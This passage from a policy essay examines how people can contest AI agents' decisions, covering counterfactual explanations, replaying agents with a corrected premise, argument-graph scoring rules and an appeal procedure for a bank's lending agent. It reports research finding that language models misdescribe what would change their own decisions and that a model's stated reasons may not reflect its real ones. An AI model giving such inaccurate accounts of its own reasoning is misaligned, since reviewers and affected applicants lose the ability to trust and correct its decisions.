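Their counterexample describes each applicant by a single number between 0 and 1, which is also their real chance of repaying. The lender wants to accept people with a chance of at least one half, but its badly fitted model accepts those between about 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 learns that she would have got the loan at just over 0.25. This shows that the model wrongly accepts people just above 0.25, but the lender was right to refuse her.

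This can also happen with real data. In German credit records, Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant whom an overfitted model refused a loan of 1,344 but would have granted one of 1,382. Asking for more money should not improve an applicant's chances, so the model is wrong somewhere near this case, but that doesn't establish that the applicant should have got the loan.

In the scoring example, the statement about income doesn't reach even this weakest level. A lender may reasonably treat incomes of 5 and 6 differently, and it has to set its pass mark somewhere. The applicant has a much stronger challenge if she proves that she has been in her job for four years. As long as the lender stands by its formula, her score of 22 makes the refusal epistemically contestable. Whether it is also normatively contestable depends on whether she would have repaid, which nobody knows. She shouldn't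 need to prove that she would have, because the lender doesn't require such proof from the people it accepts.

### When a counterfactual is evidence

Huang and Grote are a little more optimistic, partly because they ask only whether the information is enough to trigger a review. They describe two situations in which it can be enough.

A counterfactual explanation can support a challenge by showing that a decision depended on something the organisation may not use. Wachter and colleagues tested a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier marks and admission test scores. For one black student, the explanation was that the predicted grade would have been average if the test score had been higher "and you were 'white'". This is evidence that the prediction depended on race. But an explanation that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant,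 since changing it might also have altered the result.

Ruling out discrimination can take many tests. Huang and Grote point out that a woman who isn't white might still be rejected if only her race or only her gender were different, but accepted if she were a white man. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

In the other situation, a pattern holds for most people but not for this person. The vegan with thalassaemia could respond to "If you were not vegan, we would not have predicted fatigue" by explaining why the usual link between diet and iron does not apply to him. The tenancy applicant could answer "If all your payslips had named one employer, we would have accepted you" by showing her change-of-name certificate. Both would need to see why the fact they know is relevant, which is harder in the medical case.

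Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to expose errors in the data, because nothing ensures that the person gets the one that reveals the error. They propose asking people to check their record instead. This would help the loan applicant only if the record included the values the agent inferred, such as "years in job: 1", as well as the documents she supplied.

Huang and Grote also worry that organisations will choose explanations that suit themselves. A lender might prefer the statement about income, since it gives the loan applicant no reason to look for a mistake. They would therefore let people choose which changes to test. The applicant would need only one test, in which she enters her true details. When the system accepts them, she knows that the lender used something different.

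Organisations would have to limit the number of tests, because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers could help people use their tests well. That would be valuable, but the method would lose much of its appeal as an explanation that takes little work to provide.

### Asking an agent what would have changed its mind

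Most AI agents do not apply a formula that a program can search. An operator might instead ask the agent what would have changed its decision, but the answer may be wrong.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on simple predictions, such as whether a house was worth more than $1.5 million. Each model was asked to change the details so that it would have predicted the opposite, and was then given the altered details in a new conversation. The changes were usually large enough to reverse the prediction, but they were not very informative. When OpenAI's o3 had to raise a house's value above the threshold, it chose the largest available value for every feature 46% of the time.

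When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. For predictions about people's income, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. Newer models may do better, though the more capable models in this study had no clear advantage. An applicant who followed such advice might get her pay rise, apply again and be refused again.

### Rerunning the agent with a premise corrected

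The operator can learn more by running the task again, as researchers already do to find out why agents fail. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) restores the information an agent had at a particular step, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. It repeats this many times because the same agent may act differently each time. Even with the randomness setting at zero, a hosted model's output can vary with how the server groups requests.

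Some results would change on a second attempt even without an intervention. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite a dataset in which rerunning failed tasks without guidance fixed 6.9% of them. In their own tests, they replace one of the agent's actions and run the agent from that point five times, then do the same with the original action as a placebo. The difference in success rates measures the replacement's effect.

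For the tenant whose employer changed its name, the letting agency could adapt these methods as follows:

1. Restore everything the agent had just before it opened the payslips.
2. Run the task 50 times with nothing changed.
3. Run it 50 times with the change-of-name certificate in the file.
4. Compare how often the agent refuses her.

If the agent refuses the applicant in 46 of the unchanged runs and 5 of the corrected ones, the refusal rate falls by 82 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71 to 93. Five runs of each kind would not be enough for one applicant, because chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as four refusals against one about one time in five.

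The agency has to make the correction in the right place. If it only deleted "she changed jobs" from the agent's reasoning text, the agent could infer the same thing again from the payslips, or it might rely on the "unstable income" entry if that was still in the database.

The correction should also contain only the missing fact. Canale and Soulis strip free text from their replacement actions so that nobody can use it to advise the agent. A note saying "this is a reliable tenant" would be advice of that kind and would spoil the agency's test. The agent might also infer from any new document that someone wants a different answer, so the agency could add an irrelevant document to the runs without the correction.

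The same procedure works for information the agency removes, such as the maternity pay. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses a similar test for search agents, deleting one document from the results and replaying the rest of the task.

### Reading the results

A large fall in refusals is good evidence that the decision depended on the supposed job change, even if the agent never mentioned it. It doesn't prove that the premise was false, which is what the certificate is for, or show that declining people with new jobs is a fair rule.

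A premise may have mattered even if the agent keeps refusing after it is corrected. Suppose the lender's agent had also wrongly recorded three missed payments for the loan applicant, leaving her with a score of 1. Correcting only her time in the job would raise it to 10, and correcting only the missed payments would raise it to 13, neither of which would get her the loan. Correcting both would raise it to 22, which would be enough. A person who disputes several premises therefore needs a run with all of them corrected, as well as a separate run for each.

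The unchanged runs can also show that the agent decides the same case inconsistently. If it refuses the tenant in 24 of them and accepts her in 26, at least 24 of the 50 decisions are wrong, whichever answer is right. A tenant could fairly object to losing a flat through a nearly random decision. Freiesleben and colleagues apply the same reasoning to equally good models that disagree about a person, and they treat the disagreement as grounds for contesting the decision.

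Reruns show what the agent tends to do, which may differ from what it would have done on the original occasion. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) try to estimate what it would have done on that occasion, and report better results than plain reruns for an agent that controls a wireless network. For most applicants, knowing what the agent tends to do should be enough to justify a review.

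### What it costs and who could ask for it

Testing six premises separately, with 50 runs for each and 50 unchanged runs, takes 350 runs. That might be reasonable for a mortgage but excessive for a €10 phone contract. The agency could start with a few runs and continue only if the result was unclear, but it should set the rules in advance and report every run. Otherwise it could keep running tests until it got the answer it wanted.

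Preparation may cost more than the runs. The agency needs the original documents, instructions, search results and database entries, as well as the same version of the model. Wachter and colleagues recognised in 2017 that organisations would have to calculate counterfactuals at the time of the decision or keep a copy of the model. An agency that rents its model can't keep a copy, and the supplier may withdraw that version. The agency also needs simulated tools, because with real ones the agent might email the tenant dozens of refusals during the runs. Shah's method does not cover tools with real side effects.

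None of the European rights to an explanation expressly includes having the decision rerun. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR's right to an explanation could cover letting people test other details, and that the right to express a view should let them submit new evidence. Both readings seem reasonable but would still leave the operator some choice about how to reconsider the case.

Borrowers may have a somewhat stronger claim under the consumer credit directive's right to a review. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), that right applies from 20 November 2026 and covers automated assessments even if a person also took part. A borrower could ask the bank to include a rerun in that review. A tenant would probably have to persuade a regulator or a court to order one. A court could appoint an expert to do the rerun, much as the Vienna court did for CK's explanation,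 if the operator had kept what the expert needed.

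## Argument graphs that recompute a decision when a premise is struck out

The letting agency had to run its agent a hundred times to estimate how much the supposed job change had mattered. If its system recorded the arguments for and against refusing an applicant, gave each one a number and applied a fixed formula, the agency could remove an argument and use simple arithmetic to calculate how much the result changed. Formulas of this kind come from computational argumentation, a branch of AI research that represents a dispute as an argument graph, a set of claims linked by support and attack.

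### The case for argumentation

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* gives the example of a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment. Under its rules, someone is continuously employed if she has a job and has taken no career breaks. The bank turns down an applicant who took parental leave. If it tells her only that "career breaks" counted against her, she doesn't know how they led to the refusal. Seeing the rules would let her object to the step from "took a break" to "not continuously employed" because it penalises parents, and the bank could then add an exception.

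The paper argues that a contestable system needs an explanation, grounds on which to challenge it, a way to correct errors and a way for the two sides to interact. Counterfactual explanations do little for the last three, because they give the person a single statement with no reasoning steps and no chance to follow up. An argument graph could serve all four purposes, because the person would read, challenge and correct the same graph. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to provide evidence for this, and that combining the parts into a working system will take considerable engineering.

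### How an argumentative language model decides

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had language models build the graphs. Their method has three steps:

1. *Writing the arguments.* A prompt gives the model a claim and asks for one short argument supporting it. Another asks for one attacking it. In a deeper version, the model also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those two arguments.
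2. *Setting the starting strengths.* Another prompt asks the model how likely each argument is to be valid, from 0% to 100%. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own estimate that it is true.
3. *Calculating the result.* A fixed rule combines the numbers, and the system accepts the claim if its final strength is above 0.5.

The language model plays no part in the third step, so anyone who has the graph can repeat the calculation.

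The main experiments use a rule called DF-QuAD. It first combines all the supporters of a claim into one number. If their strengths are *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, the combined support is

*s* = 1 − ∏(1 − *vᵢ*)

Two supporters with strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 therefore give 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The attackers combine in the same way into *a*, and a side with no arguments counts as 0. A claim with starting strength *b* then ends at

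*b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*) if *s* is at least *a*, or
*b* − *b*(*a* − *s*) if *a* is larger.

Stronger support moves the claim part of the way towards 1, and stronger attack moves it part of the way towards 0.

### Striking out the job change

In the tenancy case, the claim might be "We should refuse this applicant", with a starting strength of 0.5. The supporting argument is that she changed jobs in April, so her income is unstable, and the model rates it 0.8. The attacking argument, rated 0.4, is that her pay was the same in all six months. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7, so the agency turns her down.

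She sends the change-of-name certificate, and the agency strikes out the job change. Support falls to 0, the refusal drops to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, and she gets the flat. The result could differ if she had also missed two rent payments and the model had rated that argument 0.5:

| Arguments for refusing her | Support | Attack | Strength of refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job change | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Refused |
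| None, after she disproves the job change | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Accepted |
| Job change and missed payments | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | Refused |
| Missed payments, after she disproves the job change | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 | Refused |

In the last case, the agency can tell her straight away that the certificate isn't enough and that she needs to address the missed payments too.

The agency might instead keep the job change in the graph and add the certificate as an argument attacking it. If the certificate has a strength of 0.95, the job change falls from 0.8 to 0.04 and the refusal to 0.32. If the certificate is rated only 0.3, the job change keeps a strength of 0.56 and the refusal stands, with a strength of 0.58. Her challenge succeeds only if the certificate is rated at least 0.5. If the agency lets the model set that rating, her challenge depends on another unexplained number, which is one reason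 it matters who judges a challenge.

### What the proofs guarantee

Freedman and colleagues prove that, in DF-QuAD, raising the starting strength of an argument on one side, or adding one to that side, never moves the result towards the other side. An argument is in favour of the claim if the path between them contains an even number of attacks, and against it if the number is odd. The certificate attacks an argument for refusal, so its path contains one attack and it counts against refusal.

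In one example, the model Mixtral wrongly judged a claim false because it had given a fallacious argument against it a strength of 0.9. Lowering that strength to 0.5 reversed the answer. Someone who tells an ordinary chatbot that its reasoning is fallacious can't be sure how the correction will affect its answer.

The guarantee covers only the direction of any change, and the combined support may not change at all. If the agency has two arguments for refusal and the model rates both at 1, disproving one leaves the combined support at 1, so the applicant gains nothing, however good her evidence. Freedman and colleagues note that another rule, quadratic energy, satisfies a stricter version of both properties, though it was slightly less accurate in their tests.

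The choice of rule can decide a case. Suppose the claim that an applicant should be refused starts at 0.5, with two arguments for it at 0.5 each and one against it at 0.8. DF-QuAD combines the two supporting arguments into 0.75, less than 0.8, so the claim falls to 0.475 and she is accepted. Quadratic energy adds them up to 1, more than 0.8, so the claim rises to about 0.52 and she is refused. An operator should therefore choose its rule before it sees any applications, and publish it.

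The proofs also don't show that the new result is right, since a forged certificate lowers the strength of the refusal just as reliably as a real one.

### Accuracy, and what the claim starts from

Freedman and colleagues tested their method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim needs several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. The table gives the share of correct answers for two OpenAI models when the graphs had one layer of arguments.

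| Claims and model | Asked directly | Reasoning step by step | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | Graph, claim starts at model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

The graphs did about as well as step-by-step reasoning when the claim's starting score was the model's own estimate. When the starting score was 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, accuracy was 7 to 9 percentage points lower. Much of the method's accuracy therefore came from an initial judgment that the graph does not explain.

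That is a serious problem for someone contesting a decision. Suppose "We should refuse this applicant" starts at 0.9 because the model formed a poor overall impression of her. With the original two arguments, the refusal ends at 0.94. She then disproves the job change, the only reason anyone has given her, and the refusal falls to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.54, so she still doesn't get the flat. The poor impression is an unstated inference that still affects the result, even though the calculation looks completely open. An operator that wants its decisions to be contestable should start every claim at 0.5, even if this makes the decisions somewhat less accurate.

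Using an argument graph may not have to lower accuracy much, but it did in one test of an existing method. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested newer models on 2,186 true-or-false questions about debates, such as whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 74.4% right when asked directly. With the method of Freedman and colleagues and a neutral start, it got 65.7% with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two.

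Han and colleagues then redesigned the graphs to present arguments from each speaker's viewpoint in the debate and to rate an argument's validity separately from its relevance. With a neutral starting strength, the new version scored 74.8%, about the same as asking the model directly. Taking the starting strength from a second model raised the score to 78.4%, but that model scored 77.0% on its own, so the arguments added only 1.4 points.

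The calculation itself did seem to help. DeepSeek scored 75.1% when the researchers gave it the finished graph, including the second model's estimate, and had it make the decision directly.

### Finding the link to change

A person facing a larger graph may not know which part to challenge. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to find out. It gives each link in the graph a weight between 0 and 1 for how much one argument bears on another. An argument with a strength of 0.8 counts as 0.4 through a link with a weight of 0.5. The weights also let a person accept an argument but dispute its link to another. A tenant who did change jobs, for example, could say that this has little to do with whether she can pay the rent.

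Their method starts from the result someone wants and works backwards:

1. Change one link's weight very slightly and recalculate the result.
2. Divide the change in the result by the change in the weight, which gives the link's sensitivity.
3. Do the same for every other link.
4. Adjust all the weights in proportion to their sensitivities, and repeat until the result is within 0.01 of the target.

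In the tenant's original graph, with both weights at 1, the job-change link has a sensitivity of 0.4 and the steady-pay link −0.2. She should concentrate on the job change, because its link has twice as much influence. Reducing that link's weight to 0.5 would be enough to get her the flat.

Yin and colleagues also prove that changing the weights can produce any result between a minimum and a maximum, both of which can be calculated. For the tenant, the refusal can end anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. But if the claim starts at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the range is 0.54 to 0.98, and no change to the weights could get her accepted. An auditor could look for cases like this before the agency uses the system on anyone.

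The researchers' own example seems to have this problem. A film is rated 0.827, but a viewer thinks it should be 0.3. Removing the link from the film's acting lowers the rating only to 0.802, and the other published figures imply that no set of weights would take it below about 0.78. To reach 0.3, the viewer would have to add an argument or dispute the rating's starting strength.

In tests on randomly generated graphs, the method always reached its target, but the researchers had chosen attainable targets. The graphs contained no real arguments, and the tests involved no people. Finding weights that produce a result doesn't justify those weights. A viewer's taste is reason enough to change a film recommendation, but an agency could use the same search to find weights that keep a tenant out after she has disproved its main argument. The sensitivities are safer to use as a guide to where evidence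 would matter most. *ARGORA* (2026) describes a related technique that measures how much each argument contributes by removing one link at a time and holding everything else fixed.

### Agents that argue with people

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes building this kind of reasoning into AI agents. In this design, a language model suggests arguments and a separate program works out which ones stand. Each argument points to the passage it came from, and the program recalculates the whole graph whenever a person changes something. For example, an agent might recommend a drug because the patient's symptoms fit a condition that the drug treats well. If the doctor adds that the patient has a contraindication, the recommendation may change to avoiding the drug.

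In the tenancy case, the pointer for "She changed jobs" would take the tenant straight to the two names on her payslips.

However, the proposal is mainly about professionals who use an agent in their own work, such as doctors and scientific reviewers. A doctor can overrule the agent, but a rejected tenant has to persuade the agency. Vasileiou and colleagues list open questions that matter to both groups, including how easily people can find a mistake in the graph, whether checking the arguments takes longer than working without the agent, and how to settle disagreements.

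*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public prototype that recalculates its answer when users change an argument's strength with a slider, add arguments or upload documents. The app allows at most two layers of arguments to avoid overloading people. But with the maximum of four supporters and four attackers for each argument, two layers contain 72 arguments, which is more than most tenants would want to read about a flat.

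### Where the arguments and numbers come from

The result follows from the graph by construction, but a language model produces the graph, and nobody knows why it chose those arguments or strengths. *MARS* (2026), a paper on malware detection, acknowledges the same limit in a system that scores a model's claims by a fixed policy. Keeping the claims lets people inspect and replay the score, but doesn't show that the claims are correct or reveal the model's internal reasoning.

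Suppose the tenant's payslips include maternity pay and this biases the model against her. The maternity pay might never appear in the graph, but the model might rate the job change 0.8 for her and only 0.3 for a man whose payslips show the same two employers. With the same argument about steady pay, the case for refusing him would end at 0.45 and he would get the flat.

In reply to the objection, Freedman and colleagues argue that the graph is a faithful explanation in the way that a decision tree is, because the system actually uses it to decide. This gives the tenant an advantage over someone who has only a model's reasoning text, because disproving the reason stated there may leave the true one untouched. Once the agency strikes out the argument about the job change, the model's high rating of it stops counting, whatever led to that rating. The advantage disappears if the claim doesn't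 start at 0.5, or if the agency lets the model replace the lost argument with a new one for refusal.

She still wouldn't learn from this that the model had treated her differently from the man. To find that out, the agency would have to compare the strengths the model gives to matched applications, much as Arcuschin and colleagues compared decisions.

Freedman and colleagues argue that people would disagree about how strong an argument is, so it makes more sense to judge the strength scores by whether the final answers are right. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) did this for several ways of measuring a model's confidence. Simply asking the model for a number worked better than considerably more complex methods. This helps a developer choose a method, but a tenant can't learn from good average accuracy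 why her job change counted as 0.8 and not 0.3.

### From true-or-false questions to patients

Most of these tests use questions with answers that researchers can look up, such as whether a statement is true or who won a debate, but they can't look up whether an agency should refuse a tenant. Freedman and colleagues accept that they still need to evaluate their method with people, and suggest that experts could contribute their own arguments in medical or legal decisions.

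The test closest to a decision about a person is medical. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) used a language model to extract arguments about nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from four clinical guidelines. Each argument comes with conditions, such as the patient's age. The system builds the argument graphs once, then, for each patient, keeps only the arguments whose conditions that patient meets.

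The researchers tested it on 360 invented patients, checking its recommendations against rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The best version matched the rules 88.2% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the same language model asked directly. Results varied widely with the model and settings, and the worst version matched the rules only 44.3% of the time.

Because all the patients share the same graphs, correcting a mistake for one can help others. Dejl and colleagues started with one patient, for whom a mid-performing version of the system had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. They adjusted the strengths of some arguments about radiotherapy and clarified the descriptions of two patient details relevant to surgery. After these changes, the match rate across all 360 patients rose from 80.1% to 87.8%.

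After the tenant's challenge, a letting agency could similarly add "the employer may have changed its name" as a standing argument against inferring a job change from two employer names on a set of payslips, and have the AI agent check the company register whenever that argument applies. Other tenants with renamed employers would benefit without having to complain or even know about the mistake. But a wrong correction would spread just as widely, and a letting agency has no equivalent of the oncologist's rules to test it against.

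## An appeal procedure for a bank's lending agent

A bank lends by written rules and keeps contracts and statements on file, so it should be able to identify wrong decisions more easily than a letting agency can. Hong Kong's banks are already experimenting with agents. More than 60% of the projects in the latest round of the generative AI test programme run by their regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), involved agents, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026). On 2 November 2026 the HKMA published its *Discussion Paper on Agentic A.I. Governance in the Banking Sector* and asked the industry for comments.

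The paper sets out preliminary views and creates no new duties, so it gives customers no rights comparable to those in Article 22 of the GDPR. It proposes that banks tell customers about their agents, offer human help and review, and keep agents' actions traceable. It also raises the question of whether Hong Kong needs a central register of trusted agents and "Know Your Agent" standards, as reported in 金融界's *香港金管局公布四项金融科技措施 涵盖AI代理及跨境支付等* (2026). A register could help a customer find out whose agent refused her, but she would still need to know why it refused her and what a reviewer has to do with her reply.

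Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, tried to fill that gap in a nine-page response to the HKMA, summarised in Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*. Thornhill's test for banks is whether a customer can identify a ground that mattered to the agent's action, has a practical way to look into it, and can get a reasoned reply from someone able to act on what the customer finds. The proposal has not been tried at a bank, and no customer study or cost measurements support it. Its value is in a fictional loan refusal, which Thornhill works through twice with different facts.

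### A retainer mistaken for the customer's own money

Mei Lau applies for a loan that requires an eligible income of HKD 30,000 a month. She earns HKD 24,000 in salary and HKD 6,000 from a client's monthly retainer. The bank's agent labels the retainer payments as transfers between her own accounts, leaves them out of her income and refuses the loan. No employee approves the refusal first.

The notice identifies the category of income that the agent excluded. It might read:

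> We counted HKD 24,000 of monthly income, and this loan requires HKD 30,000. We left out three payments of HKD 6,000 because we took them to be transfers between your own accounts. If that is wrong, you can reply here and a member of staff will look at it.

Mei can answer this in one sentence. One option in Colorado's rulemaking is a notice that lists only the data considered. If her notice had listed only "income and account activity," she would have looked for a mistake in her salary.

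A reviewer, Alex Chan, reads her statements, the payer's details, the retainer contract, the bank's rule and the agent's saved account of its decision. He corrects the label and withdraws the ground for refusal.

He does all this with ordinary records. The disputed premise is about where some money came from, and the payer's name is enough to settle it. Alex doesn't need to know why the model mislabelled the payments, just as a teller can correct a misposted cheque without knowing why a colleague made the mistake. Rerunning the agent 50 times or probing its activations would cost more and wouldn't give Mei any information she needs.

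The bank has a different reason to look for the cause. If its agent mistakes retainers for transfers whenever a client pays from a bank where the customer also has an account, other freelancers have probably lost loans too, and most of them will not write in. Correcting Mei's file won't help them, so someone would have to search past refusals for the same label.

Thornhill has Alex record three separate results: the objection is resolved, the original ground is withdrawn, and the lending decision is pending. Mei has won her argument, but the bank may not yet have checked her debts, so it has not decided whether to lend to her. A single entry such as "appeal upheld" would not show that the decision is still pending. If the bank refuses her again, it has to state a new ground.

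### A rule that counts the retainer as zero

In Thornhill's other version of the case, the agent makes no mistake. The bank excludes any retainer that the client can end on less than 90 days' notice, and Mei's client can end hers on 30. She accepts that, but she wants to know why this term makes the whole payment count as zero, and whether anyone considered that the money has arrived three times.

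Alex can confirm the calculation and show Mei the rule, but he has no document that explains why the rule exists. He asks the person responsible for the policy, and he doesn't present a plausible reason of his own as the bank's. "You've checked the calculation, but you haven't answered my objection," Mei tells him. He agrees. The refusal stands, and the bank records her objection as open.

Alex's restraint is the best idea in the proposal. A reviewer under pressure to close a case, or a language model drafting the reply, could easily write that short-notice income is riskier. That may be true, but it may have had nothing to do with why the bank adopted the rule. Diakopoulos distinguishes between explaining a decision and justifying it. Mei is asking for a justification. She already has a complete explanation, so more detail about the agent would add nothing to it.

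She has a reasonable case. Employers in Hong Kong can often dismiss salaried staff on a month's notice, yet the bank counts her salary in full. The bank might reply that firms drop contractors before they dismiss employees, and that its own records show more defaults among borrowers with short retainers. Either reply would give her a claim she could examine, and might well justify keeping the rule.

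She might win the argument and still not get the loan. If the bank agreed that zero was too harsh and counted half of such retainers, her eligible income would be HKD 27,000, which is still too low. She only just reaches the threshold when they are counted in full, so any discount would put her below it. A customer should hear this early, so that she can decide whether to pursue a complaint that may help other people more than it helps her.

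The two disputes call for different things from the bank:

| | Retainer mislabelled as a transfer | Retainer excluded by the 90-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The payments left out, and what the agent took them to be | The rule, the contract term that triggered it, and how to question the rule itself |
| Record | Statements, payer's details, contract, the agent's label | All of those, plus the bank's documented reason for the rule |
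| Reviewer | Someone who can read the file and withdraw the ground | Someone who can explain the rule, with access to whoever can change it |
| Result | Ground withdrawn, lending decision pending | Refusal stands, objection open |

The last entry is the weak point because an objection can stay open for years, and recording that nobody has answered Mei does little to help her. Thornhill's examples include time limits for replies, but these are fictional, and a bank that missed them would face no consequences.

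### Deadlines, standards and who gets to look

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) compares laws that set firm rules for handling a dispute with laws that set an open standard and leave the details to the organisation. American law on credit card bills uses firm rules. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and it can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision is an open standard, with no comparable procedure.

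Firm rules would suit Mei's appeal over the mislabelled retainer, because the evidence is predictable, a reviewer can check it quickly, and a deadline puts little burden on the bank. They fit her objection to the 90-day rule less well, because a bank that must close every case by day 30 will probably send her a stock paragraph. For that objection, it is better to require a reasoned reply to what she said, though still by a set date. If the bank has found no reason for the 90-day rule by then, it could decide her application without it.

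Kaminski and Urban also distinguish rights to a procedure from rights to a particular outcome. Thornhill's design offers only a procedure. The bank can give Mei a prompt, courteous and complete reply and still keep an unreasonable rule. To get further, she would need some other law, such as one on discrimination or unfair lending.

The bank has to do much of the work before anyone applies. Marco Almada argued in *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019) that a right to human intervention depends on designers making systems open to challenge from the start. For the lending agent, this would mean storing each income label where a reviewer can change it and recalculate the result. The bank could also put a few mislabelled retainers in test applications and check whether its notices let people find them.

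The workshop report *Challenging the Machine* (2024), by Susan Landau and colleagues, advises US government agencies on buying, building and using contestable systems. A bank that buys its agent needs the same purchasing advice. If the contract doesn't entitle the bank to the agent's labels and the evidence for them, Alex will have nothing to read when Mei complains, and the supplier will be in a strong position to charge for a change.

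Individual appeals are a poor way to discover that a rule is bad for freelancers in general. *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), a framework by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, therefore includes tools that let outsiders scrutinise a system, alongside explanations and requests for human review. It also covers how developers work, including quality checks after launch and oversight by third parties. In the loan case, a consumer group could ask how many applicants the 90-day rule turned away last year and how many of them would otherwise have qualified, which Mei can't find out from her own file.

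### What the agent's decision record should contain

All of these procedures depend on what the bank kept. An agent may take thousands of actions that no employee looks at, and the bank may later have to reconstruct why it took one of them and on what authority. No universal specification yet defines what to record, according to The Asian Banker's *How much authority should banks give AI agents*. For Mei's loan, a usable record might look like this:

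| Part | What it would contain | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Statements, retainer contract, payer's name and account | The bank, or another bank that supplied the statements |
| Tools | Each search or service the agent used, and exactly what it returned | The bank and its software suppliers |
| Premises | "These payments are transfers between her own accounts", with the evidence for it | Whoever runs the model that labelled them |
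| Rule | The version in force, the reason for it, and who can change it | The bank's policy team |
| Model | Its version and instructions | The bank and the model's supplier |
| Action | The refusal, the notice, and who or what sent it | The bank |
| Challenge | Mei's objection and evidence, the reviewer's reply, what changed and what remains open | The bank |

The appeal record should include what the agent's tools returned, which people might leave out as a technical detail. Suppose the agent's search of a bank statement returned only dates and amounts, without payers' names, so the agent couldn't tell a client's payment from a transfer. A record of the search results would show the bank this fault immediately, whereas a copy of the full statement would wrongly suggest that the agent had seen the payer's name and ignored it.

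The premises need the most care. If the agent decides to refuse Mei and afterwards writes "own transfers" in a box marked "reason", that record may be no more faithful than any other explanation a model gives of itself. The bank can avoid much of this problem by having the agent label each payment, then using an ordinary program to add up the eligible income and compare it with HKD 30,000. Changing the label from "own transfer" to "client payment" raises the total from HKD 24,000 to HKD 30,000, which changes the result of the income test. As in an argument graph, whatever led the agent to choose the old label no longer affects the total.

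Such a record doesn't have to be large. Thornhill recommends linking to records the bank already has instead of copying whole logs, which also limits how much of Mei's financial information is stored in another file. But the links have to keep working. If another system deletes a linked statement after 90 days, a customer who complains in month four can't use it.

### When the bank lacks the evidence

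An appeal is harder to handle when the right-hand column of that table contains several organisations. Suppose the bank buys its payment labels from a software company, which rents a language model from an AI company. The bank has to answer Mei, but it received only the label "own transfer". The software company may know more but has no relationship with her. The AI company may hold the model's reasoning but not know that she exists. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation in such a chain cannot see what the others are doing.

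Raymond Chan, an executive director at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), said in The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026) that if the regulator finds problems with a bank's internal controls, it will never accept the excuse that the machine caused them. The regulator would probably blame the bank, which gives banks a motive to get the evidence from their suppliers, but this doesn't give Alex access to it.

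He can manage without it for the mislabelled retainer, because the payer's name is enough to correct the label, wherever the label came from. The chain causes harm when ordinary records cannot settle the matter. For example, a supplier might label Mei's client an "unreliable payer" based on its own data. Mei's statements would show three punctual payments, but the bank could neither defend the label nor show that it was wrong. In European law, the *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores deals with one such gap.

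Banks could close more of these gaps by contract. A supplier could agree to send the evidence with each label, keep it for as long as customers can complain, and answer questions within, say, a week. If the supplier can't support a label that a customer disputes, the bank should decide without it, so that Mei doesn't suffer for an arrangement between companies she never chose.

This will be harder for some banks than for others. The industry has welcomed the HKMA's paper, but smaller banks could have difficulty with model governance, according to *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026). They probably also have the least bargaining power over a large AI company's standard terms. Contracts also work only between organisations that know in advance that they will deal with each other, so there may be no contract if a bank's agent finds and consults another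 company's agent while processing an application. "Know Your Agent" standards could help the bank identify who ran the other agent, but they would need to be extended to cover what that agent had assumed.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

Thornhill suggests comparing three ways of informing the customer in the same dispute: letting her work from ordinary records, giving her a relevant extract, or having a reviewer investigate for her. Nobody has run that comparison, but several experiments have examined parts of the procedure.

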